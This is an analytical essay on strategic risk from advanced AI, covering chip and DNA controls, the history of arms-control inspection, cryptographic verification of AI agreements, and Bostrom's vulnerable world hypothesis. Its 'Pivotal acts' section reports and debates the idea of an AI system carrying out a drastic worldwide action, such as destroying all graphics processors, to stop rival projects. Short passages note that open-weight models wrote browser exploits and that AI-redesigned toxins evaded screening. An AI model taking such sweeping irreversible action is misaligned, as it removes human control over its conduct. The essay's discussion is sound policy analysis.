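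Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, give similar advice without relying on a single forecast. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win or slow it. They would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop countermeasures to rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. According to an unsigned critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), their proposals include a new agency to respond to such weapons and an intelligence centre to watch for them.

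The critique finds a tension between Frelinger and Mueller's objection to MAIM that states may not be able to tell when a rival is close to AGI, and their own reliance on intelligence to detect dangerous uses of AI early enough to respond. The two tasks differ, since armed forces usually have to test and deploy a new weapon, which gives outsiders more to see than a training run does. A harder objection to answer is that a self-improving AI might produce new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and a country can't wait out a lead that keeps growing. *Analytical Evaluation Report* also argues that the strategy probably wouldn't be cheap, because duplicating and protecting facilities takes money and engineers away from research.

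The dominant power's targets can also make themselves resilient. A state that disperses its computing and keeps spare copies of its models becomes harder to disarm, whether it wants to defend itself or to extort others.

### Pivotal acts

Before MAIM, some AI safety researchers had discussed a more drastic form of prevention. In a 2022 essay listing reasons to expect AI to destroy humanity, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that building one safe AI would not be enough, because others would soon build unsafe ones. He concluded that the first project able to control a powerful system would have to use it for a "pivotal act" that stopped everyone else from building unsafe AI. To illustrate the power required, he gave the example of an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, but he did not offer this as an actual plan.

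The actor in a pivotal act might be a company, or in practice the AI system carrying out its instructions. The act depends on someone having a lead over rival projects, which MAIM would prevent. It also requires the project to trust its AI with a worldwide action that nobody can rehearse. Yudkowsky thought that an AI weak enough to be safe without further work would be too weak for the task.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in the same year that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. If a company plans to shut down all its competitors by force, other companies and governments have good reason to fear it, so they become less willing to cooperate on safety and more eager to get powerful AI first. Some of the company's own employees may also not want to take part. Critch preferred that a project with safe and powerful AI help governments and other institutions see the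 danger and set limits themselves.

Someone who thinks that a single uncontrolled AI would kill everyone may answer that institutions will be too slow, and that the resulting distrust is worth accepting. A project with hundreds of employees would struggle to avoid that distrust by hiding its purpose for years. Critch's objection is much weaker once a company can carry out the act, because its rivals' fear then comes too late to matter. But the company has to form the intention much earlier, while those rivals can still race, sabotage its work or ask their governments to bomb it.

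## Controls on materials and tools, and disarmament by agreement

A dominant power can sometimes disarm others without attack or sabotage by controlling a material or tool they need. This works best when the item is scarce and would-be builders can't easily make it or do without it, when someone would notice if it went missing, and when few suppliers sell it, since a threatener needs only one careless seller.

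| | Scarce | Visible | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes: making it takes a large plant or a reactor | The plants are, but a finished stock fits in a truck | Yes, mostly governments |
| Synthetic DNA | No: a short gene often costs around $100 | Only to the company that fills the order | No: dozens of companies, and some laboratories have their own machines |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes: few factories in the world can make them | Large clusters are, single chips are not | Yes: one Taiwanese company makes most of them |

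Fissile material comes closest to passing all three tests, and governments control it most strictly. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to build any and lets the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear material, while 48 supplier states coordinate their export rules. These controls have little room for error, because a thief would need only about 25 kg of highly enriched uranium for a bomb, or 0.002% of the world's roughly 1,200 tonnes. They have slowed determined states more than they have stopped them. Pakistan and Iran both built enrichment plants with stolen or smuggled designs and parts.

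Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by comparing it with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Many large companies have done this voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but the policy did not cover private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain has issued voluntary guidance, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

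Screening has done poorly in tests. Researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of the suppliers shipped them. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. But an update to the software then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

Whether suppliers report the orders they refuse may matter more than how well they screen. Suppose each of ten suppliers would catch a dangerous order 80% of the time, independently of the others. If they refuse without reporting it, a buyer who tries all ten has an 89% chance of getting the order filled. If the first refusal leads the police to stop the buyer, that chance falls to 20%.

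Since 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than its American rival Nvidia. They expect export controls to keep Huawei from catching up by 2030.

Chip controls have a gap that uranium controls do not, because a Chinese company can rent chips abroad without importing them. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in October 2026 that foreign cloud services would give China the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027, up from 1 million in 2026. The controlling government may also relax its controls in exchange for money. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip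 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

These rules govern who gets chips. Governments know much less about what the owners compute with them, and mostly rely on what developers choose to report. The European Union, for example, requires a company to notify the European Commission when it trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, but the company itself counts the operations.

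### How quickly denial wears off for AI

Chip controls can slow a state that wants to train a leading model, but they do little against someone who downloads a finished model. Nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published a model's weights.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

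General ability matters less to an extortionist than skill at something harmful. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking, China's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested slightly older models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two studies used different tests, so the higher figure in October does not mean the gap has widened again.

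An AI model six months behind the best is still dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The models' built-in safeguards may not help much. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, allow it to help develop such attacks and block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models CAISI compared it with.

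The lag gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model reveals a new kind of attack and defenders need nine months to fix the exposed systems, a six-month lag leaves them vulnerable to downloaded models for three months, and a three-month lag leaves them vulnerable for six. The dominant power may have more time than these figures suggest, because Raschka counts only public models, and laboratories' private models may have reached the same scores earlier.

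Controlling chips extends this period only a little for small groups. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Chinese developers have released the best open-weight models despite a shortage of chips, although they have used foreign hardware to do it. The shortage probably does more to limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run, which matters in a contest between states but not to a group that needs only one copy.

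### What outsiders can count

Large data centres are much easier to find than downloaded models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia mainly from commercial satellite photographs. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building to estimate how much heat the units could remove, since AI chips run hot. Four buildings had dense cooling that could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. A plume of water vapour and the blurred colours of moving fans showed that some of the buildings were running.

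The photographs could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the types from estimates of Huawei's sales. They put the site's computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, or 7% of the largest American data centre's, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 chips.

That is precise enough for a government to conclude that China is far behind, but not to enforce a limit, because the two ends of the interval differ by about 100,000 chips and a few thousand can train a powerful model. A satellite also doesn't show whether the chips are being used to train a model, design a weapon or answer customers' questions. A government would need the owner's cooperation to learn that.

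### Why inspection is hard to accept

Agreed disarmament should appeal to both sides, because arming and war are both expensive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom achieve it. Fear of cheating, the usual answer, does not fully explain this, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors look anywhere.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal how to attack the inspected state. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles learn where its other weapons are and how well its soldiers guard them. The inspecting side cannot credibly promise not to use this knowledge, which keeps a weaker state from admitting inspectors. The same commitment problem can lead a declining power to attack.

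Their condition for deterring secret cheating shows when a deal is possible. Let S be the benefit from the deal that a state would lose if it were caught, or once its new weapons became known. Let G be what the weapons would gain it, p the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, m the chance that monitors detect it in that period, and k its cost. Leaving aside the discount for delay, the state complies when

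[p + (1 − p) × m] × S ≥ p × G − k

Suppose S is 10, G is 30, p is 20% and k is 0.5. Monitors then need at least a 44% chance of detecting a programme. If the weapon would be worth 45 instead of 30, they need 81%. Suppose also that the inspecting side would learn so much from any inspection with more than a 60% chance of detection that it would rather attack than keep the deal. An agreement is still possible if the weapon is worth 30. It is not possible at 45, even though it would leave both sides better off than an arms race.

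The two requirements conflict less for some weapons than for others. Checking a ban on producing fissile material requires watching a few large, slow plants that are often civilian, while checking a ban on turning the material into bombs would require searching military bases for work that looks much like ordinary explosives testing. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could report on a ship that took years to build in the open. They reached no such deal on aircraft or armies. Checking those would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were.

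Coe and Vaynman find the same difficulty in post-1990 Iraq and in the Cold War. The three arms races together account for almost 40% of military spending over two centuries, though that figure doesn't show how much of the spending this difficulty caused. Governments also refuse inspections because they intend to cheat, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart.

### An offer from the only nuclear power

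In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its representative Bernard Baruch offered to dispose of them, but only once international controls were working. Under his plan an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with uranium mining, and could inspect any country. No permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator.

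The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before controls. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never put into effect because the Soviet Union did not consent. Neither side gave up anything, no inspections took place, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

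Coe and Vaynman's argument explains part of this failure. Foreign inspectors and geologists would have travelled through a closed country, and what they learned could have helped American bombers find their targets. American officials later worried about exposing their own secrets. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA report that recommended limiting inspections to protect those secrets, even though nothing else could assure Soviet compliance.

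The order of the steps was a separate obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and open its territory while the United States still had its bombs and could back out. Stalin may also have wanted a bomb whatever the terms, in which case no inspection scheme would have helped. A power dominant in AI would meet the same objection to the order of the steps if it proposed worldwide controls but kept its own systems until last.

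### Iraq under inspection

After losing the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had to agree to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles under UN inspection. In return, the Security Council would lift sanctions. Inspectors destroyed a great deal, and Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. But Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was good at concealment, so finding nothing later did not reassure them.

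Meanwhile the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The Iraqi office responsible for hiding weapons work also protected Saddam, and he lived in the palaces large enough to conceal such work. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind.

Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam was protecting his own life. They reject the common view, similar to part of Jelnov and colleagues' explanation, that he wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. Recordings of his meetings support their conclusion, because they show him and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

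They also argue that enough inspectors could have settled the question, because American investigators did so at modest cost after the 2003 invasion. That comparison favours their argument, since Saddam's government had fallen by then and could no longer move or hide anything. Inspectors would also have had to stay indefinitely, because Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. And he had little reason to expect that disarming would end them. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons.

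### Libya, Ukraine and Iran

In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and his longer-range missiles. American aircraft flew out centrifuge parts and other equipment, and international inspectors checked the rest. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. After Gaddafi's fall, the new government declared chemical weapons that he had kept and the inspectors had missed.

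In 2011 NATO aircraft attacked Muammar Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said during the bombing that the 2003 disarmament deal had been a way to disarm Libya before invading it. Gaddafi was far from having a working nuclear bomb in 2003, and it isn't clear that he would have had one by 2011. But his case suggests that a dominant power can keep every explicit promise in a disarmament deal and still help destroy the government that signed it.

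Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them. By 1996 Ukraine had sent all the warheads to Russia. In return it received fuel for its power stations, American money for dismantling missiles, and the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Inspectors could check the missile silos and bombers that Ukraine destroyed. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

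The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent against Russia. Ukraine would have needed to gain control of the weapons and maintain them despite opposition from both Moscow and Washington. It is doubtful that Ukraine could have done this, but if it had, Russia would have had more to fear from it.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed more extensive inspections than either. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and disabled the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium. In exchange, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted most nuclear-related sanctions. Inspectors monitored the enrichment plants and the workshops that made centrifuges, and repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. They had no routine access to military bases,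 where Iran could have worked on a bomb's explosives. Coe and Vaynman think Iran could not safely have allowed that access, because the visits would have helped the United States choose targets.

Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the deal's main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in 2025.

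In each of these cases, the weaker side gave up most or all of what it had promised. Inspectors could confirm much of this, but not what the stronger side would do after an election or a change of policy. These cases are famous partly because they ended badly. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet warheads in return for much the same assurances as Ukraine, and nobody has invaded them. But a government deciding whether to disarm will probably give more weight to Gaddafi's death than to Kazakhstan's experience.

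### Checking without exposing secrets

Negotiators can make inspection safer by limiting it to one question. In talks on medium-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first demanded access to almost any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 instead relied partly on a sensor at a factory gate. According to Coe and Vaynman, the sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This arrangement would have missed some violations, but both governments considered it good enough. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

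Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose something similar for computing. Suppose China has promised not to train a certain kind of model, and the United States wants to check:

1. Trusted devices in the Chinese data centre turn every piece of code and data that passes through into a short string, called a cryptographic commitment. The string does not reveal the data, but changing the data would change the string.
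2. The United States receives only the strings.
3. China later sends the real code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries helped to build and guard. Computers there recalculate the strings, and a match proves that China has sent the originals.
4. The neutral computers run American tests on the data. China never sees the tests, so it cannot train a model merely to pass them, and the United States sees only the results.

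Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data centres today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate already assumes that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites and that armed forces will use AI for secret work. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI in weapons, because weapons move around and no army wants to open them to inspection.

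The trusted devices are a weak point. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so each side would suspect the other of designing hidden features into its chips. Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices on the network cables. These could be made in less advanced factories, which both sides could supervise, and might take only months to develop and install. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, so that each group could run existing models but could not easily be combined with others to train a new one.

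Parts of this already work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran code that all of them had inspected on private data that none of them had to reveal. The demonstration used security features already present in some AI chips. Harack thinks these features are probably adequate for commercial models, but doubts that they would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

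A state could also run banned work at a site it never declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore recommend six layers of checks. Three are technical: features in the chips, devices on the network, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. If the six layers were independent and each had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, at least one would expose it 95% of the time. But a government that can frighten its engineers into silence defeats both whistleblowing and interviews, and the remaining four layers would expose a violation 87% of the time. Baker and colleagues add that many of the devices don't yet exist, and that a verification system could itself leak secrets or concentrate power in whoever runs it.

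Inspecting a data centre may still help someone disable it, since inspectors would learn where its power and cooling are. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive sites. This would protect military secrets but not the facility itself. A state that relies on a few data centres to keep up with a dominant power might refuse inspectors for the same reason as Saddam, even if it was complying.

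Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else. A government could use their checks to learn whether another government was training a powerful model, but not to find a few people using a downloaded model to plan an attack. A dominant power that wanted to stop those people would have to watch much smaller computers and the people who use them.

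## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the case for universal surveillance

The best-known case for universal surveillance is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019). Bostrom asks what a civilization could do if a few people anywhere could ruin it with a newly discovered weapon that was easy to make. Some of those people would be extortionists, but others would want the destruction itself, and no payment would stop them.

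### Easy nukes

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy.

His main example is a world where one fact of physics is different, and anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

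To keep this secret, Szilard would have to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. Few would listen unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the secret. The government could close every university physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder what was so dangerous, and some would work it out. Scientists in other countries would eventually discover it anyway.

Controlling the materials would be no easier. Unlike enriched uranium, glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Police could confiscate most batteries and still miss hidden ones. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would destroy many cities. Governments would respond with paid informers, constant police raids and executions on the spot. He calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

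### What the hypothesis says

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make it extremely likely that civilization will be devastated, unless the world has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

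- Preventive policing is limited. No state can watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to commit a crime, even one that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

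Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. That share is more than double the combined share killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks a smaller disaster could justify drastic measures.

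Bostrom classes "easy nukes" as a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology lets the apocalyptic residual devastate civilization. This can happen because the weapon is extremely easy to make or because it is extremely destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

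Bostrom's other types can arise without anyone wanting destruction for its own sake. In Type-2a, states or other powerful actors have strong incentives to use devastating force. His example is a world in which missile submarines are easy to track and whoever strikes first survives almost unharmed. Pimpale thinks AI could bring about something close to this. In Type-2b, a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as they might if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. In Type-0, a technology that people use in good faith turns out to have a hidden catastrophic effect.

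### How few people it would take

Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying and succeeding. If N is the number of people, p is each one's yearly chance, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds in a given year is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With these numbers, the risk is 63% a year. If only 100,000 people had the ability, it would be 9.5%, and if ten million had it, more than 99.99%. The result depends almost entirely on N × p, the expected number of successes per year, so a tenfold change in p has the same effect as a tenfold change in N. Even a risk of 9.5% a year adds up to 63% over ten years.

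Nobody knows either number. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. That would be more than 8,300 of today's 8.3 billion people. Attackers may also not act independently. If they always worked in teams of ten, the same number of willing people would make a tenth as many attempts, and the 63% would fall to 9.5%. But one successful attack might inspire others.

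The same formula shows how good preventive policing would have to be. Starting from the 63% example, the risk falls as police stop more of the attempts that would otherwise succeed:

| Share of attempts stopped | Risk in one year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 5% |

A police force that stopped 99% of murders would be exceptional, but the same success rate against this weapon would leave a 39% chance of catastrophe within fifty years.

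### Why Bostrom finds milder remedies insufficient

Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual almost by definition. Its members are willing to suffer serious harm themselves, so some would attack even if they were certain to be caught.

Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour slowing particular lines of work, such as laser enrichment, which could let states enrich uranium in smaller plants. He would also speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangers they protect against. These measures can gain time, but they are not enough if destroying remains much easier than protecting.

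Another option is to reduce the number of people who want mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving this apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing people a future weapon would require. For example, the number required might be equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. Halving the residual would then have a 6% chance of helping, because it helps only if the number required lies between the residual's new size and its old one.

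Bostrom is more hopeful about the first few years of a new weapon, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories could make it. If 1,000 people could make it instead of a million, the risk in the earlier example would be 0.1% a year, and screening those people could lower it further. He supports background checks for these specialists and wants a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a synthesis machine. But these measures protect only against particular dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

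He concludes that a general defence needs preventive policing to stop individuals and global governance to restrain states.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive preventive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how a government might use the device.

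The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing from clues such as hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a monitoring station, where an officer reviews it. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Someone who ignores repeated warnings may be arrested. People may take off the tag only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

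Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Other software and human supervisors watch for abuse by the officers. In a variant, the system shows an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the full recording only if at least ten of them think it warrants investigation. Encrypting a message would not hide it from the authorities, because the tag could record the wearer's screen.

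Bostrom says that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world GDP. At market exchange rates, it would have taken about 1.2% when he wrote. For today's 8.3 billion people, it would cost about $1.16 trillion a year, just under 1% of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion.

The $140 is an assumption about how far the price might fall, not an estimate of what such a system costs. It works out to 1.6 cents per person per hour, which has to cover the tag, data transmission, storage, analysis and staff. If each wearer triggered one one-minute review per day, the stations would need about 17 million officers working eight-hour shifts every day. At $10,000 a year each, their pay would use up 15% of the budget. Bostrom suggests that the system could still save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, if it worked as intended.

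Bostrom thinks that in the "easy nukes" world, once a few great cities lay in ruins, many people would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,300 plotters, that would mean jailing 830,000 innocent people. Making everyone wear a surveillance tag might seem mild in comparison.

Waiting for a disaster before building a surveillance system may be too late. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anybody could use it for mass destruction, but a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of its powers unused, though he admits this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate, and showing each official only the information needed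 for a particular decision.

He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one from being rushed through in a crisis. This assumes that the project's safeguards would stay in place during the crisis. But a government with a finished system and a frightened public could remove them much faster than it could have built the system from nothing.

### Why states need a different remedy

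In a world where striking first is safe, the danger is each government's incentive to use the weapons it already controls. Surveillance tags on citizens would not stop a government from starting a war. Bostrom's remedy is global governance strong enough to ban the weapons and inspect every state as intrusively as necessary. The governing institution might keep some nuclear weapons in case a state cheated.

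A pathogen that could kill billions after a single release would call for both remedies. A state that refused to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and says other states would have grounds for complaint.

Bostrom also warns that stronger domestic control may make wars between states worse. The bloodiest wars have depended on modern governments' ability to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. Better surveillance might help states verify arms treaties, but he thinks it just as plausible that, without a reliable way to settle international disputes, it would make these conflicts worse on balance. If every government adopted the tags and remained unrestrained itself, the world might be safer from lone attackers but at greater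 risk of war.

Bostrom notes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would provide sufficient global governance, without a world government. The superpower would still have to get unwilling states to accept the surveillance system. A foreign government that let the superpower tag every citizen would also be letting it listen to that government's generals, an extreme case of the problem Coe and Vaynman found with inspections. The superpower might have to bargain with an unwilling government or attack it before it could monitor anybody there.

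### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives one reason in favour of universal surveillance, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, but he doesn't conclude that such surveillance is desirable all things considered. He lists some familiar dangers, including that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion and that a pernicious ideology could permanently capture a world government.

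Critics have nevertheless objected to where the argument leads. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, treat the hypothesis as the most dramatic example yet of what happens when scholars embrace security thinking uncritically. The astronomer Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, thinks they partly misunderstand Bostrom, who proposes more drastic measures only in proportion to the threat. That is a fair reading of Bostrom, but it offers limited reassurance, because if a government has to build the system before the threat is visible, it cannot know what would be proportionate.

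### Is destruction getting easier?

Soon after a draft of the paper appeared, the economist Robin Hanson doubted in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) that individuals and small groups were becoming more dangerous. He had never seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons by lethality per dollar and found the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons about equal, though nuclear weapons also need large support teams.

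The absence of a trend is some evidence against a gradual increase, but little evidence against a sudden jump. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the top American military officer in 1945, insisted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, whose inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start one that might spread across the whole planet.

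No amount of safe experience could refute this reply. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, and in a later talk, *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), he prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is. In 1900 nobody could have threatened human extinction. By 1960 the great powers plausibly could, at enormous expense, and he thinks bioengineering now plausibly allows smaller actors to cause world-changing destruction. This would be the trend that Hanson could not find, but it rests on Nielsen's judgement rather than on a data series.

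Hanson's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger governance but not for new dangers. An unlikely disaster that would justify more governance has to be weighed against unlikely disasters that would justify less. If permanent tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe the tags are meant to prevent, the tags are worth having only if they reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than they increase the chance of tyranny. Bostrom estimates neither change, and he says that a full assessment is beyond the scope of his paper.

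### Looking into the urn

Ćirković proposes two additions to Bostrom's remedies and hopes they might make a panopticon unnecessary. One is to map possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows which inventions lead to which. Researchers could then identify the black balls and avoid developing them. He answers the objection that this is too complicated by listing experts who wrongly declared things impossible, such as Orville Wright, who said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris.

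Those examples show that experts can be wrong, but not that anyone can map where the black balls are. A good map would also be dangerous, because locating a black ball may be most of the work of inventing it. In the 1970s the American bomb designer Ted Taylor told a writer that there was a way to make a nuclear bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. According to Nielsen, the resulting book prompted at least two people to produce plausible designs. They had no plutonium or enriched uranium, so controls on those materials still gave protection after secrecy had failed.

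Ćirković also proposes studying who joins the apocalyptic residual and why. He argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of them. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death, and she later invites aliens to invade Earth. If Ćirković is right, oppressive surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop.

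A novel is weak evidence about real attackers, and Aum Shinrikyo recruited its members in democratic Japan. Even if the effect is real, its importance depends on how well the surveillance works. In the 63% example, a system that stopped 99% of attempts but tripled their number would still cut the yearly risk to 3%, while one that stopped half the attempts but doubled their number would leave the risk unchanged. The effect therefore counts most heavily against mediocre surveillance, which would take away much of the same liberty but add little or no safety.

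### Few attackers and better defences

Some critics reply that hardly anyone wants a global catastrophe. Many violent groups want something else and might settle for part of it. Those who want destruction for its own sake are rarer and perhaps less competent, and none has yet come close to causing devastation.

This is a good reason to doubt high values of p, and it also leaves some room for bargaining. But when a million people have the ability, each one's yearly chance has to be below about one in 100 million to keep the total yearly risk under 1%. The record so far comes from a world in which mass destruction was difficult. Incompetence stopped Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks, but even incompetent people could use a black ball technology.

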